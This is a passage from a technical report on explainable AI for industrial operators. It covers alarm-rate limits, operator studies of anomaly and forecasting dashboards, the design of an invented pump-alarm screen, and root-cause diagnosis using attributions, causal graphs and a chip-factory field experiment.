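A provenance record for one pump alarm can hold dozens of entries, too many for an operator to read while the alarm is sounding. How much she can read depends on what else is happening in the control room. At the Boxberg power station, four or five people run a 900-megawatt unit around the clock in shifts of 8 to 12 hours. Dix and colleagues describe a typical shift there as routine work with long periods of inactivity, and operators call a shift good when little or nothing happens. During a disturbance, they may have to follow dozens or hundreds of signals across several screens.

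Automation tends to widen this gap. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, a 2021 paper on explainable AI (XAI) by Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, points out that plants run with high autonomy in steady production but give operators very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. Many explanations will therefore arrive when operators have the least attention to spare.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

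Plants usually judge their alarm load against ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, both suggest that an operator can manage at most 12 new alarms an hour over the long term. The magazine also gives a more comfortable rate of about 150 a day, or one every ten minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers uses the same two documents to define an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage effectively, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

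These targets come largely from the experience of companies on the committees, so they are a starting point, not a measured limit of human attention. Many plants miss them by a wide margin. *Chemical Engineering* describes rates in the thousands per day as common in chemical plants.

The rates limit how long an explanation can be. The table assumes that an operator reads 240 words a minute.

| Alarm rate | Time per alarm | Share taken by a 120-word paragraph | Share taken by a 20-word line |
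|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten minutes | 10 minutes | 5% | 1% |
| Twelve an hour | 5 minutes | 10% | 2% |
| Ten in ten minutes | 1 minute | 50% | 8% |

For each alarm, an operator has to read the explanation, find the equipment, work out what is wrong, act and check the result. She has time for a paragraph on a quiet night, but near the threshold of an alarm flood, reading a paragraph would take half the time she has for each alarm. About 20 words is a sensible limit for the text that appears with the alarm itself.

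Operators need more time to understand an explanation than to read it. Kotriwala and colleagues distinguish the time a system needs to create an explanation from the time a user needs to understand it. In 2021, they knew of only one publication that had measured how long understanding takes. The five-second limit in the pump's contract covers only the time the system needs to create the explanation.

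AI alarms also add to an operator's load. If the classifiers on forty pumps each raise one false alarm a day, those alarms take up more than a quarter of the 150 a day that an operator can comfortably handle. IChemE defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires operator action. A slightly raised fault probability that calls for an inspection next month doesn't meet that definition, so it belongs on the maintenance engineer's list.

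### The anomaly dashboard at Boxberg

ABB and the plant's owner, LEAG, built the Boxberg dashboard as part of the EXPLAIN project. The operator picks a part of the plant, such as the coal mills, and sees the autoencoder's anomaly scores over time as a histogram. Selecting a bar brings up the explanations.

| Element | What the operator sees | What the operators thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Earlier anomalies with a similar pattern turn green in the histogram | Helpful mainly when someone has already found the cause |
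| Sensor contributions | A ring chart divides the anomaly among the signals | The highest rating from all five |
| Actual against expected trend | A blue line shows how the signal ran, and a red line how it should have run | Mostly "absolutely helpful" |
| Related alarms | The number and text of alarms from the same period | Rated nearly as high, because it saves searching |
| Text | A short paragraph that sums up the other elements | No rating, because the team added it after the interviews |

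The team evaluated the dashboard in September 2023 at a training centre with a control-room simulator. The team demonstrated it to a group of operators, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. Some worked in the control room and others in the field, with experience ranging from a few months to 40 years. They rated each element from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

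The operators valued the explanations largely because they would save time. To find a signal's configured limits today, operators have to open the control system's settings and compare the values by hand. They also explained that they have to search the control system's alarm list for the alarms that belong to a given problem. Dix and colleagues had doubted that a list of alarms in the explanation would add anything, since the control system already shows every alarm. The ring chart would help operators decide where to send a field operator. None of these uses requires the operator to know how the model reached its score, and Dix and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave insight into the state of the process, which goes beyond the usual aim of explaining a model.

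The operators also asked for plain signal names. The chart used power-plant equipment codes, which an experienced control-room operator can read but a new field operator can't. The team later added a decoder, though its output still needs work.

All five agreed that the AI should only alert them and must never intervene by itself. They wanted to judge whether an anomaly was real before anyone acted, and some evidence is available only on the spot. One field operator said that a person standing beside an engine can hear it running strangely. Conventional controllers already adjust valves without asking anyone, so the operators probably object to a model whose mistakes they can't yet predict. Their objection might soften after years of good results, but a 15-minute interview can't establish whether it would.

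Five interviews are weak evidence in other ways too. Even if only 55% of all operators would give the ring chart the top rating, five picked at random would all do so about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). These five all came from one plant, and the people who had built the dashboard interviewed them. They had 15 minutes to rate eight elements, or less than two minutes per element. Nobody asked them to sort real anomalies from false ones with and without the explanations, so the ratings show that they liked the dashboard, but not that it would improve their decisions. The dashboard also ran on exported data, not in the live plant.

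### When operators take importance for cause

Sensor scores did less well in the EXPLAIN project's forecasting studies. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a dashboard on site with 14 control-room operators. Eight worked at a copper plant, where the model forecast how much copper the process would recover. The other six worked at a pulp mill, where it forecast the Kappa number, a measure of how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) is left in the pulp.

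Most operators did not understand the table of importance scores at first glance. Those who knew little about AI often took a high score to mean that the sensor would affect the outcome. This reading made the pulp mill's display look absurd, because past Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa. At the copper plant, the inputs included the day of the month, which operators don't use when thinking about the process. Some operators understood the scores but disagreed with them.

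More dangerously, most participants wrongly believed that the model adjusted the important readings by itself to improve the result, and a few thought it could change the process directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators carried this idea over from the automatic control functions they use every day. An operator who thinks the system is already correcting a problem may wait for it to finish, so the pump's screen should make clear that the classifier does not change the readings or the process.

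The scores still helped operators decide where to look. Operators went first to the sensors with high scores, then used their knowledge of the process to work out what was happening. This is consistent with the enthusiasm for the ring chart at Boxberg. For the pump, the message "The model responded most to vibration" is longer than a bare percentage but harder to mistake for a diagnosis, though a plant should check this with its own operators.

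A bad explanation can also make operators distrust a good model. The EXPLAIN Project found that designers treat the model and the method that explains it as separate, while operators often don't. If the pump's screen names an obviously irrelevant sensor, the operator may stop believing the alarms as well.

### Showing how uncertain a model is

The copper and pulp dashboard also showed how often the forecast variable had fallen within certain intervals, to indicate the model's precision. Operators sometimes mistook these intervals for the range in which they should keep the process. Even after the researchers corrected this, participants generally didn't use the figures to judge the forecast. The EXPLAIN Project reports similar trouble with uncertainty bands, the shaded areas around a forecast line, which only some users understood.

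Its guidebook nevertheless recommends showing uncertainty, because a forecast without it can mislead. Both positions can be right if the problem is how the uncertainty is displayed. Control rooms have many shaded bands and limit lines that mean "stay inside", so operators can easily misread a band that means "the model may be off by this much".

For the pump, a count might work better. "Technicians found a fault after 7 of the last 10 alarms like this one" does not look like an operating limit, and it describes something that happened in the plant. But ten alarms is a small sample. If the alarms are independent, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, so the screen should show the 7 and the 10 rather than "70%".

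### Past episodes and what-if questions

Operators already have their own way of explaining a deviation. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani et al., 2025) describes how ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants did this. They first plotted related variables on one chart and looked for anything odd in the last eight hours. If that didn't explain the deviation, they searched for a similar situation weeks, months or even a year earlier to see what had worked then.

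Zhang and colleagues built a prototype around this habit. The operator sets a target zone, for example a Kappa number between 27 and 32. Among past episodes in which Kappa stayed in that zone, the program finds the five most similar to the present. A bar chart compares each sensor's importance then and now, and a panel plots past and present readings together. The researchers call the past episodes counterfactuals, although the program doesn't search for the smallest change in readings that would bring Kappa into the zone. Because the episodes actually happened, the plant can produce those readings.

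Five operators from one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. Four preferred both the past episodes and the importance scores for understanding a forecast. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the past episodes alone and one chose both. Some relied mostly on the historical comparison, regardless of their survey answers. They were dissatisfied when an old episode didn't match current readings closely. They also wanted to know its date, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening at the time.

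The prototype attached some sensor names to the wrong data. The team found this error too late to fix and told participants to treat the prototype as a mock-up. The preference for combined explanations may still hold, but answers about what to adjust are hard to trust when the sensor names are wrong.

In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) let pulp operators help design the interface. They interviewed five operators, then worked with six in pairs on paper sketches, which the operators could alter or throw out. All the groups liked the idea of a forecast they could change. An operator drags a planned action or an outside influence, such as wet wood chips, onto the graph, and the program recalculates the forecast. Three operators who had not taken part earlier tried a clickable mock-up and were generally positive. One said that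 they currently guess a lot. Testing a mock-up cannot show whether the recalculated forecast would be right.

The graph might well be wrong, for the same reason that operators misread importance scores. A mill can lower Kappa by raising the H-factor, which combines cooking time and temperature. But operators raise the H-factor when Kappa is too high, so high values of both may appear together in the historical data. A model trained on those data could learn to forecast a higher Kappa from a higher H-factor, and operators who followed the graph would do the opposite of what they should. Before offering such a tool, a supplier needs to test it against deliberate changes in the plant or a simulation based on the chemistry.

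### Image inspection and detail on request

The EXPLAIN project's image-inspection users included end-of-line operators at electronics manufacturers, who decide whether a product passes, sometimes with a model that flags possible defects. These operators need to know which inspection criterion the product failed and where the camera image shows it. A heatmap shows only the location, so users found it very helpful to see a picture of a compliant component as well. They also suggested collecting images with unclear or wrong explanations and adding them to the training data.

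In all of these settings, people asked for something to compare with, whether a good component, a past episode or an expected trend. The time they have to make the comparison varies. An inspection operator checks many images a day, while a pulp operator may wait hours for a change to take effect.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend that a display start with an overview and let users open the details when they want them, as operators already do with their control systems. Kotriwala and colleagues also favour moving from simple to detailed explanations, and cite research in which more transparency made people worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. According to the EXPLAIN Project, an explanation inside the process display is easier to relate to what the plant is doing, while a separate one causes less confusion but competes for attention.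 The Boxberg operators, whose screens were already full, could imagine either a separate screen or one they could call up when needed.

Alternatively, the system can determine when to show more. In *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, Aharari (2026) proposes rules for two food lines, one checking trays of frozen seafood and the other monitoring oxygen indicators on a conveyor. When the model's confidence is above 0.90, the operator sees only the verdict and a few basic figures. Between 0.60 and 0.90, faint marks appear on the image and the operator can ask for more. At 0.60 or below, the full evidence opens automatically. If a mistake would be serious, it opens automatically at any confidence up to 0.90. Aharari built two prototype screens and outlined how to evaluate them, but reports no tests with users.

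These rules would spare operators a lot of reading, but they show the least evidence when the model is confident and wrong. If a loose sensor bracket pushed the pump's alarm probability to 0.95, the operator would see only the prediction, even if the consequences were serious. The pump's display should show the extra detail when a sensor check fails or the pump runs outside the conditions in the training data, because neither trigger depends on the model's confidence.

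### What happens to the operators' feedback

The Boxberg dashboard had buttons to confirm or reject an anomaly and a field for comments, which raised more concerns in the interviews than anything else. Operators feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything and the model would learn to stop showing real anomalies. They liked the comment field, which reminded them of their shift books, but expected colleagues to leave conflicting explanations for the same event.

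The pump's history holds only ten bearing failures, so one wrong rejection by the operator would remove a tenth of them from the training data. She also has to respond before anyone has opened the pump. It would be safer to record her opinion and the technician's finding separately, and to retrain only on findings that an engineer has reviewed. The EXPLAIN Project also suggests expert review, along with giving more weight to experienced people. Weighting by experience is risky, because a veteran who has never seen the new fault may object most confidently.

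Operators will also stop giving feedback if it doesn't benefit them. In the workshops run by Hashmati and colleagues, one operator expected that rating forecasts would be fun at first and then tiresome, since it brought her no direct benefit. The EXPLAIN Project notes that retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so an operator won't see the effect of a comment during the same alarm. The adjustable forecast appealed to operators partly because their corrections would immediately improve the forecast they were using. Operators also liked statistics that showed the model improving, but they rejected competitive scoring, and one pointed out that they were all working towards the same goal.

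If the operator responds to an alarm by selecting "send technician", the program could copy the sensor's name, the reading and her comment into the work order. This would save her some typing and give the plant a record of why she acted.

### Assistants based on language models

At Boxberg, a program writes the text summary without a language model, by filling the gaps in a fixed paragraph according to rules. For example, it writes "very high" when the anomaly score is above the 75th percentile of the scores used to set the threshold. The wording is stiff and can mislead, since a quarter of those scores count as "very high". But the same numbers always produce the same sentence, and an engineer only has to correct a bad rule once to fix it for every alarm.

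A language model could also answer follow-up questions, which fits what some operators want. The operators Hashmati and colleagues interviewed wanted to deal with an AI system much as they would with a colleague, briefly and directly, but without having to be tactful. One wanted it to respond with a question or a suggestion of its own. They were describing what they wanted from future systems, and operators don't have time for a conversation during an alarm flood.

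The EXPLAIN Project's 2025 guidebook reports that initial experiments suggested language models could be an intuitive way for users to understand other models and their results, but it warns that language models can invent content and that users may rely on them too much. The false boiler alarms in Saleh and colleagues' maintenance system suggest that acceptance is a poor measure of whether an assistant helps. A plant that tries one should count how often users reject its wrong recommendations as well as how often they follow its correct ones.

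A template is enough for the text that appears with the pump's alarm. An assistant might be useful afterwards, when the maintenance engineer wants to search years of logbooks for similar faults, because she then has time to check its answer against the original entries.

### Two screens for the pump alarm

The wording and numbers below are invented. When the alarm probability reaches 0.90, the first screen shows:

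> Pump 17 alarm. Model responded most to vibration: 9 mm/s, normal 2–4. Sensor signal OK, mounting unchecked. Standby ready. Send field operator.

This message takes under six seconds to read. It leaves out the 0.90, which the operator might take for a failure rate. It includes "Mounting unchecked" because a loose bracket would pass an electrical check, and "sensor OK" alone would suggest that the pump really is shaking. The last sentence comes from the plant's procedure for this alarm, not from the classifier. If the pump is running at its new speed, the message becomes "Pump 17 alarm. Speed outside the model's training range. No sensor named. Send field operator."

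The second screen opens when the operator asks for it. At the top, it plots the last hour of vibration, temperature and motor current, each against a shaded band labelled "readings from healthy running, not operating limits". Below that, it lists the three contributions, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05, under the heading "What the model responded to, compared with a healthy pump". It also includes a note that high vibration and high temperature together raised the probability more than the two did separately.

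The screen shows the two most similar past alarms next to the contributions. Technicians found a worn bearing on pump 9 in one case and a loose sensor bracket on pump 22 in the other. The operator can see that the same pattern has had two causes, and the field operator knows to check the bracket before anyone orders a bearing. If no past alarm is close enough, the screen shows that there is no match. It also lists other alarms from the same cooling circuit in the last ten minutes and shows how many of the last ten similar alarms led technicians to a fault. The operator records what she did and why at the bottom of the screen, and the technician later records what was wrong in a separate field.

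When a power dip sets off alarms on all forty pumps at once, forty copies of the first screen would overwhelm the operator. A single line such as "40 cooling-water pumps in alarm since 14:03. Check shared power supply." would be more useful, with the individual alarms one click away. The contract would have to be changed to allow this, because it currently requires the supplier to name a sensor for every alarm within five seconds.

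## Using explanations to find the cause of a failure

The second screen for the pump alarm lists two past alarms with the same pattern of readings. A worn bearing caused one and a loose sensor bracket caused the other, so the field operator knows where to look but not what to repair. The root cause is the physical or software fault that started a failure, rather than a signal that reflects it. An attribution ranks signals, and different faults can produce the same ranking.

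### From an alarm to a confirmed cause

The six steps below use the invented alarm on pump 17 as an example. If waiting could wreck the pump or hurt someone, the operator stops the pump first and diagnoses the fault afterwards from the stored records.

1. Confirm the reading. Vibration is 9 mm/s, against a normal 2 to 4. The operator checks that the value still varies slightly from second to second, as a working vibration sensor's does, and that the unit is right.
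2. Check the trace. The records should show that all three readings came from pump 17 and were seconds old, and that nobody had recently changed the averaging program or the classifier.
3. Read the attribution. Compared with a healthy pump, vibration contributed 0.55, temperature 0.25 and current 0.05. Two readings are high, so a cause that accounts for only one of them is incomplete.
4. List rival causes. The list needs at least one fault in the machine, one in the measurement and one in the model.
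5. Choose the check whose result would differ most between the rivals, starting with the cheapest.
6. Record the finding, including the evidence for it and the causes that the checks ruled out.

The first two steps take a few minutes and are sometimes enough to find the cause. For example, if an update has removed the conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the trace shows that, and nobody has to visit the pump.

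The fourth step is still worth doing when the attribution looks convincing. Operators at the Boxberg power station told Dix and colleagues that variations in coal quality, start-ups and shutdowns can all cause anomalies, and these can happen without a broken part. Field operators there also keep a log book of past repairs. An entry such as "bracket loose, bearing checked and sound" is more useful to the next technician than "fixed", because it records both the fault and what was ruled out.

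### Telling three causes apart

For the pump, the main possible causes are a worn bearing, a loose sensor bracket and a running speed that the training data did not cover. The table lists what an engineer would expect to find in each case.

| Evidence | Worn bearing | Loose sensor bracket | Speed outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running speed | In the old range | In the old range | Outside the old range |
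| Start of the high vibration | Usually grows over days or weeks | Sudden or erratic, often after maintenance | At the change of speed |
| Handheld vibration meter on the bearing housing | High | Normal | High |
| Bearing temperature | Often high, sometimes only later | Unaffected | May rise, then level off |
| Stored waveform | Knocks at the bearing's fault frequencies | Irregular rattle | Peaks that shift in proportion to speed |
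| Other pumps at the same speed | Normal | Normal | Also high |

The high temperature makes the bracket a less likely cause, because the bracket can't heat a bearing. The bracket could still be the cause, because unusually warm cooling water on the same afternoon might explain the temperature.

The handheld meter distinguishes a loose bracket from the other two causes. Suppose the last 20 alarms with this pattern came from ten worn bearings, six loose brackets and four unfamiliar speeds. Suppose the meter reads high 95% of the time when the pump is shaking and 5% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each cause's share of past alarms by the chance that the cause would produce the observed reading, then scales the products to add up to 100%.

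| Cause | Before the check | After a high reading | After a normal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 50% | 70% | 8% |
| Loose bracket | 30% | 2% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar speed | 20% | 28% | 3% |

If the operator has already read the speed from the motor's drive and found it in the old range, a high meter reading means there is about a 97% chance that the bearing is worn, which justifies opening the pump.

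A second attribution method would not help here. Vibration should rank first whichever of the three causes is correct, so agreement between the methods would not change the percentages.

An unfamiliar speed doesn't prove that the bearing is sound, since a pump can run faster than before and also have a worn bearing. The technician can separate the two effects by comparing pump 17 with other pumps at the same speed, or by returning it to its old speed and measuring again.

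### Why the top-ranked sensor may be healthy

So far, the high vibration reading has at least come from the right sensor. An autoencoder rebuilds normal readings and scores each sensor by its reconstruction error, but a fault in one sensor can also produce a reconstruction error in another.

Take two sensors that normally read the same, and a model that rebuilds both as their average. The first sensor fails and reads 2 while the second correctly reads 0. The model rebuilds both as 1:

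$$\begin{pmatrix} e_1 \\ e_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both sensors show an error of size 1, so the explanation attributes half of the anomaly to each, although only the first has failed. A little noise then determines which one ranks first.

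The healthy sensor can even rank far ahead of the failed one. Any two weights that add up to 1 rebuild matching readings perfectly, so training on normal data may not produce equal weights. If the model rebuilds each reading as 0.8 times the first sensor's plus 0.2 times the second's, both come out as 1.6. The error is then 0.4 for the failed sensor and 1.6 for the healthy one. With squared errors, the healthy sensor accounts for 94% of the anomaly.

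Process engineers call this smearing and already knew it from contribution plots, which are bar charts that divide a statistical monitoring model's alarm score among the measured variables. The arithmetic is the same because those models also estimate each variable partly from the others.

A remedy is to replace each sensor's reading in turn with the value that best fits the other sensors, and recalculate the total error each time. Suppose three matching sensors read 3, 0 and 0, and the model rebuilds each reading as their average, 1. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, for a total of 6. Replacing the first reading with 0 brings the total to zero. Replacing the second or third with its best value, 1.5, only reduces the total to 4.5, so the first sensor is the one that disagrees with the others.

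With only two sensors, the test can't show which one is wrong, because changing either reading to match the other removes the whole error. The plant then needs an independent measurement, such as a reading from the handheld meter.

### How often the ranking finds the right component

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, measured how serious this is in industrial control systems (ICS). They used 156 manipulations of single sensors or actuators, 67 from attacks that staff had staged on water treatment and distribution systems in Singapore and 89 from a simulated chemical process. They knew which component each manipulation had altered, and they ranked the components by prediction error at the moment each detector raised its alarm.

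| Detector | Manipulations detected | Altered component ranked first | Altered component in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR, a linear model of each signal separately | 128 | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD, which compares each signal with its own normal pattern | 130 | 18% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% |
| GRU network | 86 | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM network | 113 | 24% | 66% |

The last three rows show neural networks that predict all signals together. Even the best of them ranked the right component first in less than 40% of cases. An earlier study reported success on eight of the ten attacks it evaluated, but its dataset contained 32.

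AR and PASAD, which gave the worst results, model every signal separately. A fault in one sensor therefore cannot disturb their estimate of another, so smearing inside the model can't explain their poor rankings. Fung and colleagues think the separate modelling is itself the likely reason, because neither detector can account for how components affect one another. When other components respond to the manipulation, the detectors flag them as abnormal too. Such responses can also mislead the neural networks. In one attack, staff falsified the reading of a chemical sensor, and the control system responded by shutting down a reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own error was too small to raise an alarm, and the GRU network detected the attack more than 100 seconds later, when many other signals had drifted.

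The timing of the input data strongly affected the rankings. The networks used the previous 50 time steps, which were mostly normal if the alarm came early and dominated by side effects if it came late. When LEMNA, an attribution method designed for security software, used the data just before the alarm, it placed the altered component about 25% of the way down the convolutional network's list on average. This improved to 11% when the input began exactly when the manipulation did. Engineers in a working plant won't know the exact start, but if they have stored readings, they can try several windows and see which components rank first.

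Attribution also helps with failures that raised no alarm. For manipulations the convolutional network missed, LEMNA still placed the altered component 11% of the way down the list on average, while the ranking by raw error worsened from 16% to 33%. If a technician finds a worn bearing that the pump's classifier never reported, it is therefore worth running an attribution on any readings the plant kept.

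LEMNA did well on actuators with a continuous setting but badly on those with a few fixed states, such as a valve that is either open or closed, so an investigator should check on/off valves directly even if they rank low. Fung and colleagues got the best rankings by averaging the raw error with scores from two attribution methods, giving those methods extra weight for actuators. They seem to have chosen that weight using the same manipulations they tested it on, so the improvement may be smaller at another plant.

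They also asked seven people who work with control systems, most of them in security roles, how useful such lists would be. Lists of ten components that left out the altered one 5% of the time scored 4.29 out of 5. When the lists left it out 40% of the time, the score fell to 1.57. The three networks' real top-ten lists left it out 28% to 34% of the time, which is closer to 40% than to 5%.

*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) reports results that look better. It trained a classifier to separate 1,000 observations containing an anomaly from 1,000 normal ones, then ranked the variables by their importance to that classifier. With very few exceptions, the labelled causes ranked highest. But the data came from computer servers, and for each anomaly the evaluation showed exactly as many variables as there were labelled causes, a number an operator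 wouldn't know.

Much of the other work starts from Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. In *Explainable machine learning in industry 4.0*, Carletti, Masiero and colleagues (2019) developed a way to score how much each variable contributed to a detection and tested it on synthetic and industrial data. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection for Knowledge Discovery in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a later paper by Carletti, Maggipinto and colleagues with the chip maker Infineon, explains that engineers need such scores because a detector may combine hundreds of variables into one number, which doesn't help them find the cause.

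*An explainable artificial intelligence approach for unsupervised fault detection and diagnosis* (Susto, 2022) applies SHAP and a version of this score to three sets of recordings from rotating machines with mechanical faults, and uses the resulting rankings to diagnose the fault. This can work if each fault produces a distinct ranking. The pump's three causes produce the same ranking, so telling them apart would require more informative inputs, such as the strength of the knock at a bearing's fault frequency.

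### What causal graphs and plant drawings add

In a causal graph, each quantity is a point with an arrow to every quantity it directly affects. If a strainer before the pump clogs, the pressure at the pump's inlet falls, the pump shakes and delivers less water, the process gets warmer, and a controller opens a valve to compensate. An explanation that ranks quantities by how far they are from normal may put the valve's position first, although the valve is working correctly.

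With the graph, the engineer looks for abnormal quantities that have no abnormal quantity upstream:

$$R = \{\, v \in A : \mathrm{pa}(v) \cap A = \varnothing \,\}$$

A is the set of abnormal quantities, and pa(v) is the set of quantities with an arrow leading directly to v. Here only the inlet pressure qualifies, so the technician checks the strainer. If the plant has no inlet pressure sensor, both vibration and flow qualify. The engineer then has to look for something that could disturb both, and will find the strainer in the graph only if someone has included it.

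To account for sensor faults, a causal graph needs separate points for the true vibration and the measured vibration. Westinghouse's rules made the same distinction between "the sodium is high" and "the sensor reads high". A worn bearing changes the true vibration, which can have further effects on the machine. A loose bracket changes only the measurement, so it should have no effect beyond the alarm unless a controller uses that reading. In the attack on the chemical sensor, the false reading had real effects because a controller used it.

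Plant drawings and the control program are good sources for the arrows in a causal diagram. A piping diagram shows which equipment the water reaches next, and the control program shows which reading controls which valve. Historical data alone often can't show which variable affects which. In the pulp mills' data, for example, high Kappa numbers led operators to raise the H-factor.

Drawings can also restrict the model itself. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with Carnegie Mellon University, describes a detector that trains only on physical connections that exist in the plant. The project reports that the detector performs about as well as the best existing methods with fewer parameters. Restricting the connections gives a fault in one sensor fewer routes to distort the estimate of another. Two sensors on the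 same bearing are still connected, so the smearing between them would remain. Comparable detection also doesn't show that the rankings are better.

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticises LIME, SHAP and LEMNA for concentrating on individual inputs. It instead uses factorization machines, which also model how pairs of inputs interact. This could show that a pump is running while its tank is already full, even though each reading alone would be normal. But the method doesn't identify which input in a pair is the cause and which is the effect, so it can complement a causal graph but not replace one.

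A graph may be missing a connection, such as a bypass pipe that someone has opened but the drawing doesn't show. Control loops also create circles in the graph. The temperature moves the valve and the valve changes the temperature, so tracing upstream never reaches a first cause. The engineer can break the circle by adding times, so that the temperature at 14:00 affects the valve at 14:01, which affects the temperature at 14:05. This works only if the clocks are accurate enough to put the events in order.

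### A field experiment in a chip factory

The strongest way to confirm a suspected cause is to change it and see what happens. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes such a test at a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, that makes high-power transistor chips. The factory's yield, the share of chips that pass the final test, varied for reasons the company didn't fully understand.

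They trained a model to predict the yield of 1,197 production batches from 3,614 measurements taken across 200 manufacturing steps. They then computed SHAP values and added them up for each step k:

$$\Theta_k = \sum_{j \in P_k} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} |\varphi_j^{(i)}|$$

Here φ is the SHAP value of measurement j in batch i, M is the number of batches and Pₖ is the set of measurements belonging to step k. An implantation step, which adds impurities to the silicon to change its conductivity, ranked first with 4.18. An etching step, which removes material, ranked second with 2.30.

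The engineers couldn't adjust these measurements directly, but they could choose which machine carried out each step. They split one new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and sent each group through a different combination of the machines that the model associated with low or high yield. All other steps were identical. The table gives the yield on a scale from 0 to 100. The average past batch scored 82.1.

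| | Implantation machine with low predicted yield | Implantation machine with high predicted yield |
|---|---|---|
| Etching machine with low predicted yield | 38.2 | 50.6 |
| Etching machine with high predicted yield | 85.7 | 86.0 |

Changing only the etching machine raised the yield by 47.5 points, while changing only the machine for implantation, the top-ranked step, raised it by 12.4.

Senoner and colleagues explain that the ranking depends on how often a problem occurs as well as how much damage it does, and the factory had used the bad implantation machines more often. In an invented example where a machine handles a share p of the batches and lowers their yield by d points, its average absolute SHAP value is 2dp(1 − p). A machine that lowers yield by 10 points in 40% of batches scores 4.8, while one that lowers it by 30 points in 5% of batches scores 2.85. A ranking across all batches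 can help a manager decide where to spend the year's repair budget, but it can't identify what ruined a particular batch.

After the experiment, the factory's experts suggested that the bad implantation machines were prone to particles that made chips fail, and that the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers at four positions. The evidence for the scratches is much stronger. If particles and scratches damaged chips independently, a cleaner implantation machine should help more when scratches aren't ruining many of the chips. In the experiment, it helped by 12.4 points when the wafers were scratched but only 0.3 points when they weren't. Each group had six wafers, so this difference may be due to chance.

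The best combination of machines reduced yield loss by 21.7% compared with the average past batch. The company then used the method on another product and reported 51.3% less yield loss after changes to two etching steps. The second figure compares February to June 2020 with July and August, without a control group, so other changes during those months may have contributed.

The method can't find a cause that never varied. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. The data contain no batches made at the correct temperature, so the method can't link temperature to the defects. Likewise, if all forty pumps had always had the wrong grease, no attribution would identify the grease as the cause.

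### Language models as investigators

An agent built on a language model could do some of the searching, because it can call other programs. For the pump, it might fetch the trace, look up the piping diagram, find similar log entries and propose causes to check. The language models that Stanzione and colleagues tested on storage faults did very badly, but an agent like this could use documents and records of past repairs as well as recordings.

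A plant can test whether an agent identifies the right cause by replaying old alarms with the technicians' findings hidden. In the invented history of 20 alarms, an agent that always answered "worn bearing" would be right half the time, so a useful agent has to score above 50%. The plant must also hide any later log entries that reveal the cause.

For each cause it proposes, the agent should list the records it used and a check that could disprove that cause. For example, "Worn bearing, unless the handheld meter reads normal" gives the technician a test whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive the explanation is. An explanation such as "Worn bearing, because vibration is high" adds nothing to the alarm.

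### When the fault is in the model

Comparing explanations with the physical process can also expose a bad model. Senoner and colleagues trained a decision tree on the same factory data. In the tree, the worst etching machine had no negative association with yield, which the experiment contradicted. A linear model gave every measurement from the etching step a weight of zero. Both models were easy for engineers to read, but both would have led them away from the scratched wafers.

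A model can also respond to something real but irrelevant. Suppose the camera model on the bottle-cap line rejects faulty caps accurately, but its heatmaps highlight the conveyor belt. In the training photographs, most faulty caps turn out to be on a dark belt and most good ones on a light belt, so the model has learned to use the belt's colour.

The heatmap is only a clue, because the method that made it may be wrong. To test the suspicion, an engineer swaps the belts in the images and leaves the caps unchanged. If many of the model's predictions change, it depends on the belt. Swapping can leave visible edges around the cap, so she also photographs real faulty caps on the light belt.

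The engineer can fix this by cropping out the belt or by collecting images of faulty and good caps on both belts, then retraining the model. Active learning, in which the program selects images for people to label, can reduce the work. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way for people to teach the model, while explanations help people understand the model. A common version selects the images the model is least certain about. It could miss this fault, because the model may be very confident about a cap on a dark belt. The engineer should therefore choose some images herself, based on the heatmaps.

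She then repeats the same tests on the repaired model, with 200 new images for each. The results are invented.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images: correct verdicts | 196 | 193 |
| Images with the belt swapped: changed verdicts | 62 | 3 |
| Real faulty caps on the light belt: caught | 138 | 190 |

A supplier who reported only the first row would conclude that the repair had made the model slightly worse. The ordinary test images contained the same shortcut as the training images, so using it raised the model's score. A heatmap that now highlights the cap wouldn't be enough to show that the repair worked either, since the model could now be using another irrelevant feature, such as the lighting.

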